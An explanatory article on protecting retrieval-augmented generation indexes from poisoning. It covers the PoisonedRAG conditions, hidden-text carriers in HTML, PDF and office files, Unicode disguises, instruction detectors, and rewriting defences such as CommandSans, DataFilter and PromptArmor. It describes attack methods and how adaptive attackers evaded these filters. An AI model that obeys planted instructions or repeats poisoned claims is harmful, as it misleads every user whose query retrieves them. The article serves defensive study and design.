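# Protecting retrieval indexes from poisoning: sanitising, provenance, filtering and expiry

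## How a retrieval index works and how it is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a stored collection of text as well as what it learned in training. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits researchers at Facebook AI Research with introducing the method in 2020. Operators like it because they can update what the system knows by changing the collection, without retraining the model. But anyone who can get text into the collection can also change the answers. Poisoning means placing content there in order to change later answers or actions. Operators defend against it by cleaning text before they store it, recording where each passage came from, ranking and filtering passages by trust, warning the model about doubtful ones, and retiring entries after a set time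 or once someone finds them to be bad.

Suppose a software firm runs a help-desk assistant on such a system. The firm builds its collection from three sources: its official policy pages, manuals published by outside vendors, and posts on its customer forum. According to the official refund page, customers have 30 days to claim a refund. Someone then falsely claims in a forum post that the firm refunds any purchase within 90 days, and the firm's software collects the post along with everything else on the forum.

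### From document to answer

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a RAG system into an ingestion phase, which runs when a new document arrives, and a serving phase, which runs when a user asks a question. The official refund page goes through ingestion as follows.

1. **Extraction.** A program fetches the page, discards menus and layout, and keeps the text. It may also keep text that no human visitor to the page can see.
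2. **Chunking.** The program cuts the text into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Mu and colleagues describe the compromise over size: large chunks bury the main point, and small ones break up the sense. Operators commonly settle the size by trial on a small validation set.
3. **Embedding.** A separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Some systems store word-frequency statistics for keyword matching instead, or use both.
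4. **Storage.** The chunks, their embeddings and their metadata (the page's address, say, and the date) go into a searchable store, the index.

Serving begins when a customer asks how long they have to claim a refund. The system embeds the question and gives every chunk a similarity score, S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where Q is the question, T is a chunk, f_Q and f_T are the models that embed them, and Sim is a standard measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k; many experiments set k to five. Production systems often add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate chunk together and reorders the candidates. The program then pastes the selected chunks and the question into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from the material supplied.

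The similarity score measures whether a chunk is about refunds, regardless of whether it is true or who wrote it, and the forum post is as much about refunds as the policy page. In a basic system, the model receives both chunks as plain text, one after the other, with 30 days in one and 90 in the other.

### Two conditions for a successful poisoning

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) established the framework for this field. It appeared in February 2024 and was presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The paper considers an attacker who picks a target question Q and a false target answer R, and who can add a few texts to the index but cannot read it or query the model. It derives two conditions that a malicious text P must meet.

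The *retrieval condition* requires P to be among the top-k chunks for Q, because the model receives only those chunks. The *generation condition* requires the model to give the answer R when P is the only context. This test is easier than real use, where P shares the prompt with other chunks that may contradict it. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces R on its own is more likely to produce it alongside other chunks, though their attack succeeded less often when most of the retrieved chunks were clean.

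The two requirements can conflict. A bare copy of the question would rank near the top for that question but contain no answer, and a persuasive false passage might rank too low for the system to fetch it.

Success is usually expressed as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended result occurs. For M target questions, it is the number answered with the attacker's answer, divided by M. Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public datasets, adding five malicious texts per question and retrieving five chunks. On Natural Questions, whose index held 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia, the ASR was 97% with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model. It was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. They also tried simpler attacks, which meet only one of the conditions or meet both imperfectly. The results on Natural Questions were these:

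| Injected text | Malicious share of retrieved chunks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the question | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage, with no effort to make it rank well | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A text built to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

In the top row, the system retrieved the planted text every time but almost never gave the wrong answer, so a retrieval rate cannot stand in for an ASR. The false passage written without any attempt to make it rank highly filled fewer than half the slots but still changed 69% of the answers, because fewer than five copies of a falsehood can be enough to mislead the model. A defence that halves the number of poisoned chunks retrieved may therefore reduce wrong answers by much less than half.

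The 97% figure comes from a setting that favours the attacker. The attacker planted five malicious texts and the system retrieved only five texts, so hardly any genuine evidence reached the model. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 chunks per question, about a tenth were malicious, and the attack success rate on HotpotQA was still 41%.

Later studies tested the original attack under less favourable conditions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran it on 100 HotpotQA questions with the open model Llama-3-8B. The attacker's target string appeared in 60 answers when they planted one text per question and in 96 when they planted five. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B was barely more resistant, with 57 and 95. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that an ordinary reranker, trained only on harmless text, cut the attack's ASR on Natural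 Questions from 72.6% to 34.8%. They attribute this to the reranker processing the question and chunk together, which lets it detect the incoherence of a passage with a question stitched into it.

Chunking can also weaken an attack, because a chunk boundary may split the planted text. Hu and colleagues point out that many experiments missed this effect, which can occur in working systems, because their documents were too short to be cut. Slightly rewording the user's question could halve an attack's effect. These findings lower the estimate for the 2024 attack but don't rule out stronger ones, since Hu and colleagues went on to build an attack that works despite both chunking and rewording. Chunking gives the software firm little protection, because a forum post of three sentences fits inside one chunk.

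### What counts as a success

An ASR depends on its denominator. *GuardRAG* (2026), a study of a filtering defence, counts successes over all the queries tested, whether or not the system retrieved any poison, and reports retrieval separately. Other studies count only the cases in which the planted text reached the model. If the attacker's answer never appears without the planted text, the two figures are related simply:

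ASR = (probability of retrieval) × (probability of the attacker's answer, given retrieval)

A system can retrieve planted text much more often than it repeats what the text promotes. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied systems that search the live web and write reports. Text planted on one page reached the system in 57–76% of runs. In 38–51% of those runs, the report mentioned the product or place that the text promoted. Multiplying the ranges puts the share of all runs affected between 22% and 39%.

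The measured success rate also depends on how a study checks for the attacker's answer. Most studies search the output for the target string. Dahal and Xiong found that string in 17 of 100 answers even when the index was clean, so some of the "successes" in a poisoned run are not caused by the poison. They also used a second model to classify whether each answer endorsed the false claim. With one planted text per question, string matching counted 60 successes and the second model counted 35, with nine more left uncertain. If the help desk answers that the policy page allows 30 days, although a forum user claims 90, the answer contains the attacker's string but still serves the customer well. String matching remains useful for comparing studies, but the second model's count is a better measure of harm where a reply can quote a claim in order to reject it.

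### False facts and hidden instructions

The forum post about refunds makes a false claim. The model treats the claim as evidence and reports it, as the system's designers asked it to do with retrieved text. In indirect prompt injection, the retrieved text instead contains instructions that the model may obey, for example to send every customer to a particular website. Mu and colleagues likewise distinguish data poisoning, which corrupts the evidence, from indirect attacks, which use outside text to carry commands to the model. Both kinds of text can be stored in the index as ordinary chunks, and both must be retrieved before they can affect the model.

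Planted instructions look out of place in a reference text, but false facts may not, so they can be harder to detect. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reranker cut the attack success rate of planted instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of plain false passages only from 37.0% to 27.6%. The instructions in that test were crude, so the first result probably overstates the reranker's effectiveness. Still, a scanner that looks for commands addressed to a model will not flag a false sentence saying that refunds last 90 days. To catch that sentence, the firm needs to know who wrote it or what the real rule is.

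### Three attackers

The attacker who needs the least is an outsider who can post to a source the system indexes. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary Reddit comments and wiki edits, and as few as 13 added words were enough for the results above. After early publicity about their work, the moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that their forum was a target of such posts and changed their practices. Zhang and colleagues also fairly criticise much of the poisoning literature for assuming that attackers can write to the index, when many companies' collections are closed to outsiders. The software firm has given up that protection by indexing its forum.

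An attacker may instead control a source that the firm has approved. Someone who breaks into a vendor's website can alter a manual, which then arrives from the right address with nothing wrong in its provenance record. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include this attacker in the threat model of *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, a study of indexes that take in new content continuously. They also assume that the attacker may know about simple admission checks and write text to pass them. This kind of adaptive attacker is a harder test of a defence than a fixed set of old attacks.

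The hardest attacker to keep out is an insider with valid credentials, such as an employee who edits the refund page and changes 30 to 90. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) examined edits of this kind in United States tax guidance. A check that only verifies signatures will admit any document the insider signs, so against this attacker it is no better than no defence. The edit also barely changes the passage's embedding. Raising a tax deduction by $50,000 left the old and new passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical direction. The altered page therefore ranks about where the original did, so the attacker meets the retrieval condition without extra work, and the edit removes the correct chunk that might have contradicted it.

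### Why stored poison differs from a bad prompt

Poison in an index reaches every user whose question retrieves it, even if they have done nothing unusual, whereas a malicious prompt that a user types or pastes affects their own conversation. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacker needs only the ability to write to the database, and doesn't have to change the user's question or do anything when it is answered. If 40 customers a day ask the help desk about refunds and the false post sways a third of the replies, it will cause about 400 wrong answers if it takes a month to find.

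The delay is likely because targeted poison has little effect on other questions. Zou and colleagues asked their poisoned system 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The malicious texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. A firm that checks its assistant with a random sample of questions could pass it every week while it still gave the wrong refund rule.

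Xu and colleagues treat exposure as the period from when a poisoned entry first becomes retrievable until its containment, when queries stop returning it. Detection alone does not end exposure. Containment can come well before the purge, when the entry is physically deleted from the live store. Deleting a poisoned forum post may not end the exposure if the assistant has already written its contents into a summary or its own memory.

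### Where a control can act

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) recommends layers of defence along the whole pipeline. An operator can act against poisoning at seven points between a document's arrival and its removal.

| Point on the path | What a control can do | At the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Decide which sources and accounts may add content, and authenticate them | Hold posts from new forum accounts for review |
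| Extraction and chunking | Sanitise the text by removing or rewriting risky content | Strip commands addressed to the model; check any post that states a refund period |
| Storage | Record provenance (where a chunk came from, who wrote it to the index and when), lineage (its links to the texts it came from and those made from it) and an expiry date | Mark the chunk as a customer post, with its account and date |
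| Retrieval | Rank or filter by a trust score attached to the chunk or source; skip expired entries | Answer refund questions from policy pages only |
| Between retrieval and prompt | Compare the retrieved chunks and drop suspect ones | Flag the 90-day chunk because it contradicts the 30-day page |
| Prompt | Show the model a trust label, a statement of reliability beside each chunk | Label the chunk as an unverified customer post |
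| After discovery | Revoke the entry and anything derived from it, then purge them | Hide the post at once, trace any summary that repeats it, and delete both |

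## Removing hidden and disguised text before indexing

When the software firm's program collects a vendor's manual, it may extract sentences that nobody at the firm has seen. Whoever prepared the file can set text in white on a white page, place it beyond the page's edge or store it in a comment, and many extraction programs will copy it with the rest. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) built PhantomText, a toolkit of 19 such techniques, and tested it on five popular document loaders, the programs that turn Word, HTML and PDF files into text for a RAG system. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios and also worked on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM.

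Sanitising at this stage means removing such text, and undoing disguises in the rest, before the system cuts the document into chunks.

### The cleaned copy and the archived original

A firm that sanitises its documents keeps two versions of each. It chunks and embeds the cleaned text for the index, and stores an exact copy of the original file in an archive that queries cannot reach. Each chunk's metadata includes a hash of the original, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. An auditor can use the hash to find the original and confirm that nobody has altered it since the firm archived it, though the hash alone does not prove who wrote the file.

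The firm has to clean chunks before embedding them because hidden words affect the embedding. If it cleaned them only when assembling the prompt, hidden words about refunds could still lift a chunk into the top-k and push out a genuine one.

If the firm learns that its cleaner has missed a class of invisible characters or has been mangling tables, it can correct the rule, rerun the cleaner over the archived originals and re-embed the chunks whose text has changed. Without the archive, it would have to fetch every page again, and some would have changed or vanished. The choice of extractor alone can make a large difference. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the output of three common web extractors through the same quality filter, and 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one of the three. That filter selects training data for language models and is much stricter than anything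 a help desk would use, so the figure overstates the effect on an index.

A record of what the cleaner removed is also useful, since hidden text is itself a sign of tampering. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw bytes with the cleaned text, logging every dropped or replaced character, and raising an alert when the raw version contains invisible characters. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for software that screens job applications, leaves a visible marker wherever it deletes a suspected instruction, so that a reviewer can see where text was removed.

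The arrangement fails if the assistant can open the archive. For example, a feature that lets the model "read the full source document" would expose it to the hidden text.

### The cleaning steps

For an ordinary web page, the work runs in this order:

1. The program parses the HTML into a tree of elements and works out which style rules apply to each.
2. It deletes what a browser would not show: comments, scripts, metadata, elements that the styling hides, text positioned off the screen, and text too small or too faint to read.
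3. It applies a policy to text written for screen readers, such as alt text (the description attached to an image) and ARIA attributes (labels that explain buttons and menus to blind users).
4. It removes invisible characters and converts disguised ones to their ordinary forms.
5. It cuts the result into chunks and embeds them.

Much of the second step would be worth doing even without attackers. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) found in *HtmlRAG* that real web pages averaged over 80,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), more than 90% of them styles, scripts, comments and other material of no use to a reader. Their cleaning rules reduced pages to 6% of their original length, but those rules also delete the styling. Deleting it before checking for hidden text makes matters worse, because the cleaner can then no longer distinguish hidden sentences from visible ones.

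The fourth step has to come before any search for suspicious phrases, since an invisible character inside a word stops a simple filter from matching it. It should also run on the whole document before it is chunked. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), any slice of normalised text remains normalised, but two normalised pieces joined together may not be.

Indexing all alt text and deleting all of it both carry risks. Attackers can plant instructions there that sighted visitors won't notice, but in a help-desk article it may be the only text that explains a screenshot, so deleting it all will leave some questions unanswerable. The firm could index alt text from its own pages and discard alt text from the forum, or store alt text as a separate chunk marked as an image description.

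### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width characters, which are invisible, and letters from different alphabets that look identical. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, repaired disguised text in three steps. The first removed zero-width characters. The second used a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic "а", with the Latin letters they imitated. The third applied NFKC, a standard conversion that turns stylistic variants, such as full-width letters, into plain ones. Each step repaired only its own kind of change. Together they restored 97% of the documents attacked with zero-width characters byte for byte.

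A filter that removes only a short list of characters can miss other hidden ones. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, strips control characters, zero-width characters and the marks that reverse text direction. Its list omits the Unicode "tag" characters, an invisible copy of the basic English character set. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that almost no font displays these characters, yet several leading models process them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. *ResumeShield* deletes the whole Unicode category of format characters, which includes the tags.

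That broader rule damages text in other languages. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character to keep certain letters from joining, and several Indian scripts use similar characters to control letter shapes. Both *enclawed* and *ResumeShield* would delete these characters. Converting look-alikes to Latin does more damage to a Russian document, because ordinary Russian words contain many letters that resemble Latin ones. The firm could convert only words that mix alphabets, but it would then miss a disguised word written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

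More thorough tables remove more substitutions but also do more damage. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Unicode's list of look-alikes, which covers about 6,565 characters, removed 98.0% of the substitutions, compared with 61.8% for the 47-pair table. But with the full list, four of the nine detectors misclassified more human writing as AI-generated, and with the short table none did. The developer paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the list is meant for detecting look-alikes. A cleaner can use it to flag a document for review without rewriting the text.

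NFKC can also change the meaning of text. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so 10⁹ becomes 109, and it expands fractions, so a 1¼-inch bolt becomes an 11/4-inch bolt. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and recommends NFC for general text, which changes only how a character is encoded, not how it looks. The firm could store NFC text and run its filters on a temporary NFKC copy.

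### PDFs, office files and pages built by scripts

Deciding what a reader can see is harder in a PDF than in a web page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that a PDF viewer draws each character from shapes stored in a font, while a text extractor looks up the character in a separate table. The PDF standard does not require the two to agree. A page can therefore display "SAFE" while the extractor returns "FRAUD", even though the page contains no hidden text to delete.

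Liu and Ming identified 25 gaps of this general kind and tested them on 16 PDF programs. Every gap affected at least one program, and no program avoided them all. Adobe Acrobat was exposed to 9 and PyPDF, a widely used Python library, to 20. OpenDataLoader, an extractor with a built-in filter for hidden text, blocked 3 of the 11 gaps that rely on hiding text but did not block a font table that assigns the wrong letters.

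The most reliable remedy is to render each page as an image and run optical character recognition (OCR) on it, so that the system receives what a person would see. On academic papers, this took over 20 seconds per file, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for a scanner that Liu and Ming wrote to look for suspicious structures. Exempting long files to save time may let hidden text through. In Liu and Ming's tests of the Gemini web chat, none of the 25 gaps worked on documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked on a 120-page document, apparently because the service had switched to text extraction.

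The fast scanner is suitable only for deciding which files need a closer look. It raised a high-confidence font warning on 6.81% of the academic papers, and all 30 that Liu and Ming inspected by hand were harmless. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, reduces the amount of OCR needed in another way. His tool first looks for text that resembles an instruction to a model, then renders only that part of the page and checks whether the words are visible. It caught the planted instructions in all 26 test files, which hid text in nine ways. Its false-positive rate was about 0.092% in an evaluation covering 3,402 documents. Like other scanners for instructions, it would miss a hidden false statement.

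These checks need the original file, because extracting plain text from a PDF discards the positions, colours and fonts that show a sentence to be invisible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested detectors on generated PDFs with and without hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a classifier for prompt injection, missed many of the hidden instructions when given only the extracted text. A detector that used both the file's structure and its text reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.960. All the files came from one generator, and *CrackedPDFs* does not claim that the result would hold for real documents.

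A tool that cleans office files also has to restore visible text that extractors drop. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Li found 19 places where at least one extractor copied hidden text and 12 where at least one dropped visible text. The dropped text included footers, which appeared in 56% of a sample of 1,000 Word documents. If a manual states its maximum safe pressure in a footer, the index may omit that limit. Most extractors also ignored number formats, so a budget that Excel displayed as $1,000 was extracted as 1,000,000.

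Li found the same structures in many innocent files. For example, 71% of presentations contained speaker notes, so a rule that rejected every file with hidden text would reject most presentations. Li's tool, Prism, applies the display rules of the Office format to work out what a reader would see. It handled 28 new attack files correctly and took about half a millisecond per document. Layouts that those rules don't settle go to a slower check, which renders the page and takes about 12 seconds each time. Nearly every presentation needs this slower check. The fast check still missed text half a point high.

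SVG images are written in markup that can include titles and descriptions for screen readers, so they raise the same question as alt text. Pages built by scripts are harder to handle. The downloaded file may contain almost no text until a browser runs its code, so a simple parser indexes a nearly empty page. Running the code in a browser solves that, but the page's owner can then show the firm's crawler something different from what customers see.

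### What extraction does to code and tables

Some of the worst damage to documents comes from extractors built to collect prose. *AICC* (2025) compared code samples extracted from web pages with the correct versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. A parser based on a language model scored 0.909, while the popular extractors Trafilatura and Resiliparse scored 0.131 and 0.064. Trafilatura often removed indentation, which affects what a Python program does. Tan and colleagues found that converting HTML to plain text also scrambled tables and discarded headings, and that models answered questions better when given cleaned HTML instead.

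For a software firm, preserving code and formatting matters as much as security, because customers will paste the code it gives them. The firm can index cleaned HTML that keeps headings, tables and code tags, and skip code when converting look-alike characters. However, attackers can then put disguised characters in the code.

### The OpenRAG-Soc measurements

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how well cleaning works against planted instructions. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media. Each page uses one of five carriers (places to put an instruction): hidden spans (1,330 pages), text styled to sit off-screen (1,280), alt text (1,280), ARIA attributes (980) and zero-width characters (1,330). About half the pages are variants with a visible instruction. Each page with an instruction has a harmless counterpart.

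The tests covered four open models: Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The retrievers were BM25, a standard keyword method, and several embedding models, including E5 and BGE. The system normally retrieved five chunks. Here the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of queries for which the model followed the planted instruction.

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitising markup | Normalising Unicode | All defences |
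|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA attributes | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of the five | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

The first column already reflects some protection, because the prompt in every setting included an instruction not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. Sanitising cut the ASR of hidden spans, off-screen text and alt text by 60% or more but did not reduce that of zero-width characters. Normalising reduced the ASR of zero-width characters but not of the other three. Neither had much effect on ARIA attributes, which sanitisers often keep because screen readers depend on them, but these had the lowest ASR before either defence was applied.

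The last column includes a third defence, which required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. The system regenerated any sentence without a citation. Guo and Wei give no ASR for sanitising and normalising together without this rule. Taking the lower of the two separate ASRs for each carrier gives an average of about 10%, so cleaning probably accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall from 24.9% to 4.7%, and the citation rule for the rest.

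Sanitising and normalising the text had small measured effects on retrieval quality and speed. With both applied, mean reciprocal rank, a score that is higher when the first relevant chunk appears nearer the top, fell from 0.462 to 0.450 on harmless pages. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalising added five. A firm that stores the cleaned text incurs the ingestion part of this delay only once per document. These figures come from social-media-style pages, so they are weak evidence of how much cleaning would damage a Persian manual or a page of Python.

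Guo and Wei repeated the test on 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and forums, first with the original instructions and then with a set adapted to the defences. Adapting the instructions raised the ASR from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence, from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitising, from 19.1% to 22.2% with normalising and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all the defences on. The ranking of the defences did not change. Guo and Wei did not test attackers who know the system's full prompt, which they left for future work, so a determined adaptive attacker might do better.

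They attributed 31% of the attacks that still succeeded to zero-width or look-alike characters that survived inside code samples, where cleaners remove less to avoid breaking the code. In another 20%, the user's question happened to resemble the planted task. The remaining 49% used instructions in the visible body of the page. A cleaner that keeps all visible text will keep these instructions, so catching them takes a detector that examines what they would have the model do.

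## Checking and rewriting visible content before indexing

Cleaning leaves visible commands and false statements in place. To stop them at ingestion, the firm has to examine the content itself, which it can do in four ways.

| Check | Input | Decision | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The text of a chunk | Hold text that is improbable as language | Misses fluent poison |
| Instruction detector | The text of a chunk | Hold text that resembles a command to a model | Misses false facts and unfamiliar kinds of command |
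| Removal or rewriting | The whole document, sometimes with the user's question | Delete or reword suspect passages and index the rest | Changes genuine wording and keeps false facts |
| Claim comparison | Figures from the document and the same figures from other sources | Hold a figure that other sources contradict | Misses figures that it cannot extract or that appear in only one place |

### Perplexity

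Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model works through the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent prose. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a screening method in which a model scores every text in an index and the operator treats those above a chosen threshold as poisoned.

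The method works against text that an algorithm has optimised to rank highly, which often looks like a jumble of words. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) used a threshold of 200, because all such strings had scored above 1,000 in earlier tests.

Poison written by a language model is much harder to separate from clean text. In *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), perplexity had an AUC of 0.53 on poison from GPT-4o. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned text scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Poison from a Llama model was a little easier to detect, but catching 80% of it meant also flagging 60% of the clean text.

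A good result may also depend on how the researchers generated the poisoned passages. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) set a perplexity threshold meant to flag 1% of clean text. It missed all the original PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, but only 6.2% of the new passages they generated from the same attack's template for a medical collection. Padding those new passages with clean prose then defeated the threshold, because perplexity is an average over the whole text. Some query-time filters score parts of a text separately for this reason, as *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes.

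Perplexity is useful to the firm only as a low-compute screen for machine-optimised gibberish. It can't separate a help-desk sentence promising refunds for 90 days from one promising them for 30, because both are equally fluent. Genuine error logs and lists of part numbers may well score high.

### Detectors for embedded instructions

An instruction detector is usually a small classifier that scores how closely a text resembles a command to a model. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them on three benchmarks. Two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate assistants that use tools to read email or look up orders. The third, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, so its texts are closer to the documents in an index.

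Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 harmless passages from software README files, business emails and web pages. The first column of figures below gives the share of those passages that each detector flagged at its default setting. The other columns give the share of planted instructions it caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless passages flagged | Caught in AgentDojo | Caught in τ-bench | Caught in BIPIA |
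|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which caught almost nothing in AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which likely explains the difference. PIGuard was also trained on many of the attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts, and it caught those no more often than instructions absent from its training data. The detectors seem to work on text whose form resembles their training data. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular detector would lower its detection rate, so Liu treats all these rates as upper bounds.

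False positives also depend on the text's format. One detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of web pages but 66.9% of the harmless records in τ-bench. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of README passages, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. A firm that indexes cleaned HTML could therefore run the detector on a plain-text copy.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections when attacks are rare. Suppose the firm screens 100,000 chunks, of which 50 contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 82% of them and flags 1% of harmless chunks will flag 41 malicious chunks and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the firm deleted everything flagged, it would lose about 24 harmless chunks for each malicious one removed.

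### Removing the suspect passage

The firm can keep its assistant more useful by deleting only the suspect words instead of blocking the whole text. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *CommandSans*, using AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the assistant. A detector that blocked whole texts stopped every attack, but the assistant completed only 7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% with no defence. Their own tool, CommandSans, which deletes only the suspect words, cut the attack success rate from 34.7% to 3.5% with no loss of ordinary performance.

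CommandSans deletes each token that it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI system. It is meant to keep instructions to people, such as a request to post a form. It doesn't need to know the user's question, so it is suitable for use at ingestion, before anyone has asked one. On BIPIA, the basic version cut the attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%. On questions about code, the rate only fell from 35.5% to 35.0%, because the tool removed the instructions but left the malicious code beside them. A second version, with extra training on attacks, did better on AgentDojo but worse on BIPIA, where the rate was 26.5%.

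In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to copy out a text without the instructions planted in it. They used about 19,000 ordinary examples into which they had inserted instructions from other examples. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the two strongest attacks succeeded over 42% of the time without a defence and at most 0.2% of the time with DataFilter. The assistant completed 79.4% of ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 81.4% without it.

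DataFilter uses the user's request to decide which instructions are out of place. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the request. It stopped every AgentDojo attack, but only by discarding every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. A firm that ran such a filter at ingestion could lose most of a product manual, because manuals are mostly sentences like "Hold the reset button for ten seconds."

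In an outside test, *AutoDojo* (2026) found DataFilter much less effective than its developers had. On the benchmark's daily-life tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, DataFilter reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 80.0% to 32.0%, and that of attacks generated by the benchmark from 90.5% to 66.5%.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model, with no extra training, to check a text for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. A program then finds the copied words in the text and deletes them. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean AgentDojo texts and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. With the older GPT-3.5, those rates rose to 11.24% and 15.74%. When Wang and colleagues reproduced PromptArmor with a slightly different prompt, it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 72.2%, partly because it sometimes removed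 harmless text.

The results against adaptive attackers depend heavily on how hard the attackers try. Wang and colleagues first wrote attacks addressed to DataFilter itself, and at most 1% succeeded. They then reported an automated search in which a strong model, knowing the defence, repeatedly revised the attack, succeeding in 83% of cases against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor. Shi and colleagues had earlier found PromptArmor robust to the adaptive attacks they tried. Some of the successful texts in the automated search posed as a necessary step in the user's own task.

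Das and colleagues had human experts attack CommandSans. The experts had the source code and could see which words the tool removed, but they didn't have the trained model. Their attack success rate was 2.8%, compared with 34.4% with the defence off. They got past the tool by breaking up key words with punctuation and by presenting a command as a compliance rule for someone else. Retraining dealt with the first method, but Das and colleagues acknowledge the second as a limit of their approach. This test was less demanding than the automated search, so it doesn't show that CommandSans is the stronger tool.

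### What rewriting costs

A model can paraphrase the whole document, rather than delete words from it, in the hope that planted commands stop working. Pai (2026) tested this in *PARSE* on 122 real documents, including company filings, regulations and medical abstracts, with planted instructions that a model had written in each document's professional style. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate only from 25.4% to 24.6%, while the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed fell from 91.8% to 82.8%. One filing reported that a division's sales had risen by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, but the paraphrase mentioned only "substantial revenue growth."

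PARSE, Pai's own method, tries to keep the facts while it rewrites:

1. A model scores how much the document tells its reader what to do, from 0 to 1. Documents below 0.5 get a plain paraphrase and skip the remaining steps.
2. For the others, the model lists the facts and scores each sentence for the likelihood that someone planted it.
3. A stronger model rewrites the document. It neutralises sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly rewords those between 0.3 and 0.6, and copies the rest.
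4. A last check looks for every listed fact in the result. If any is missing, the system tries the rewrite once more.

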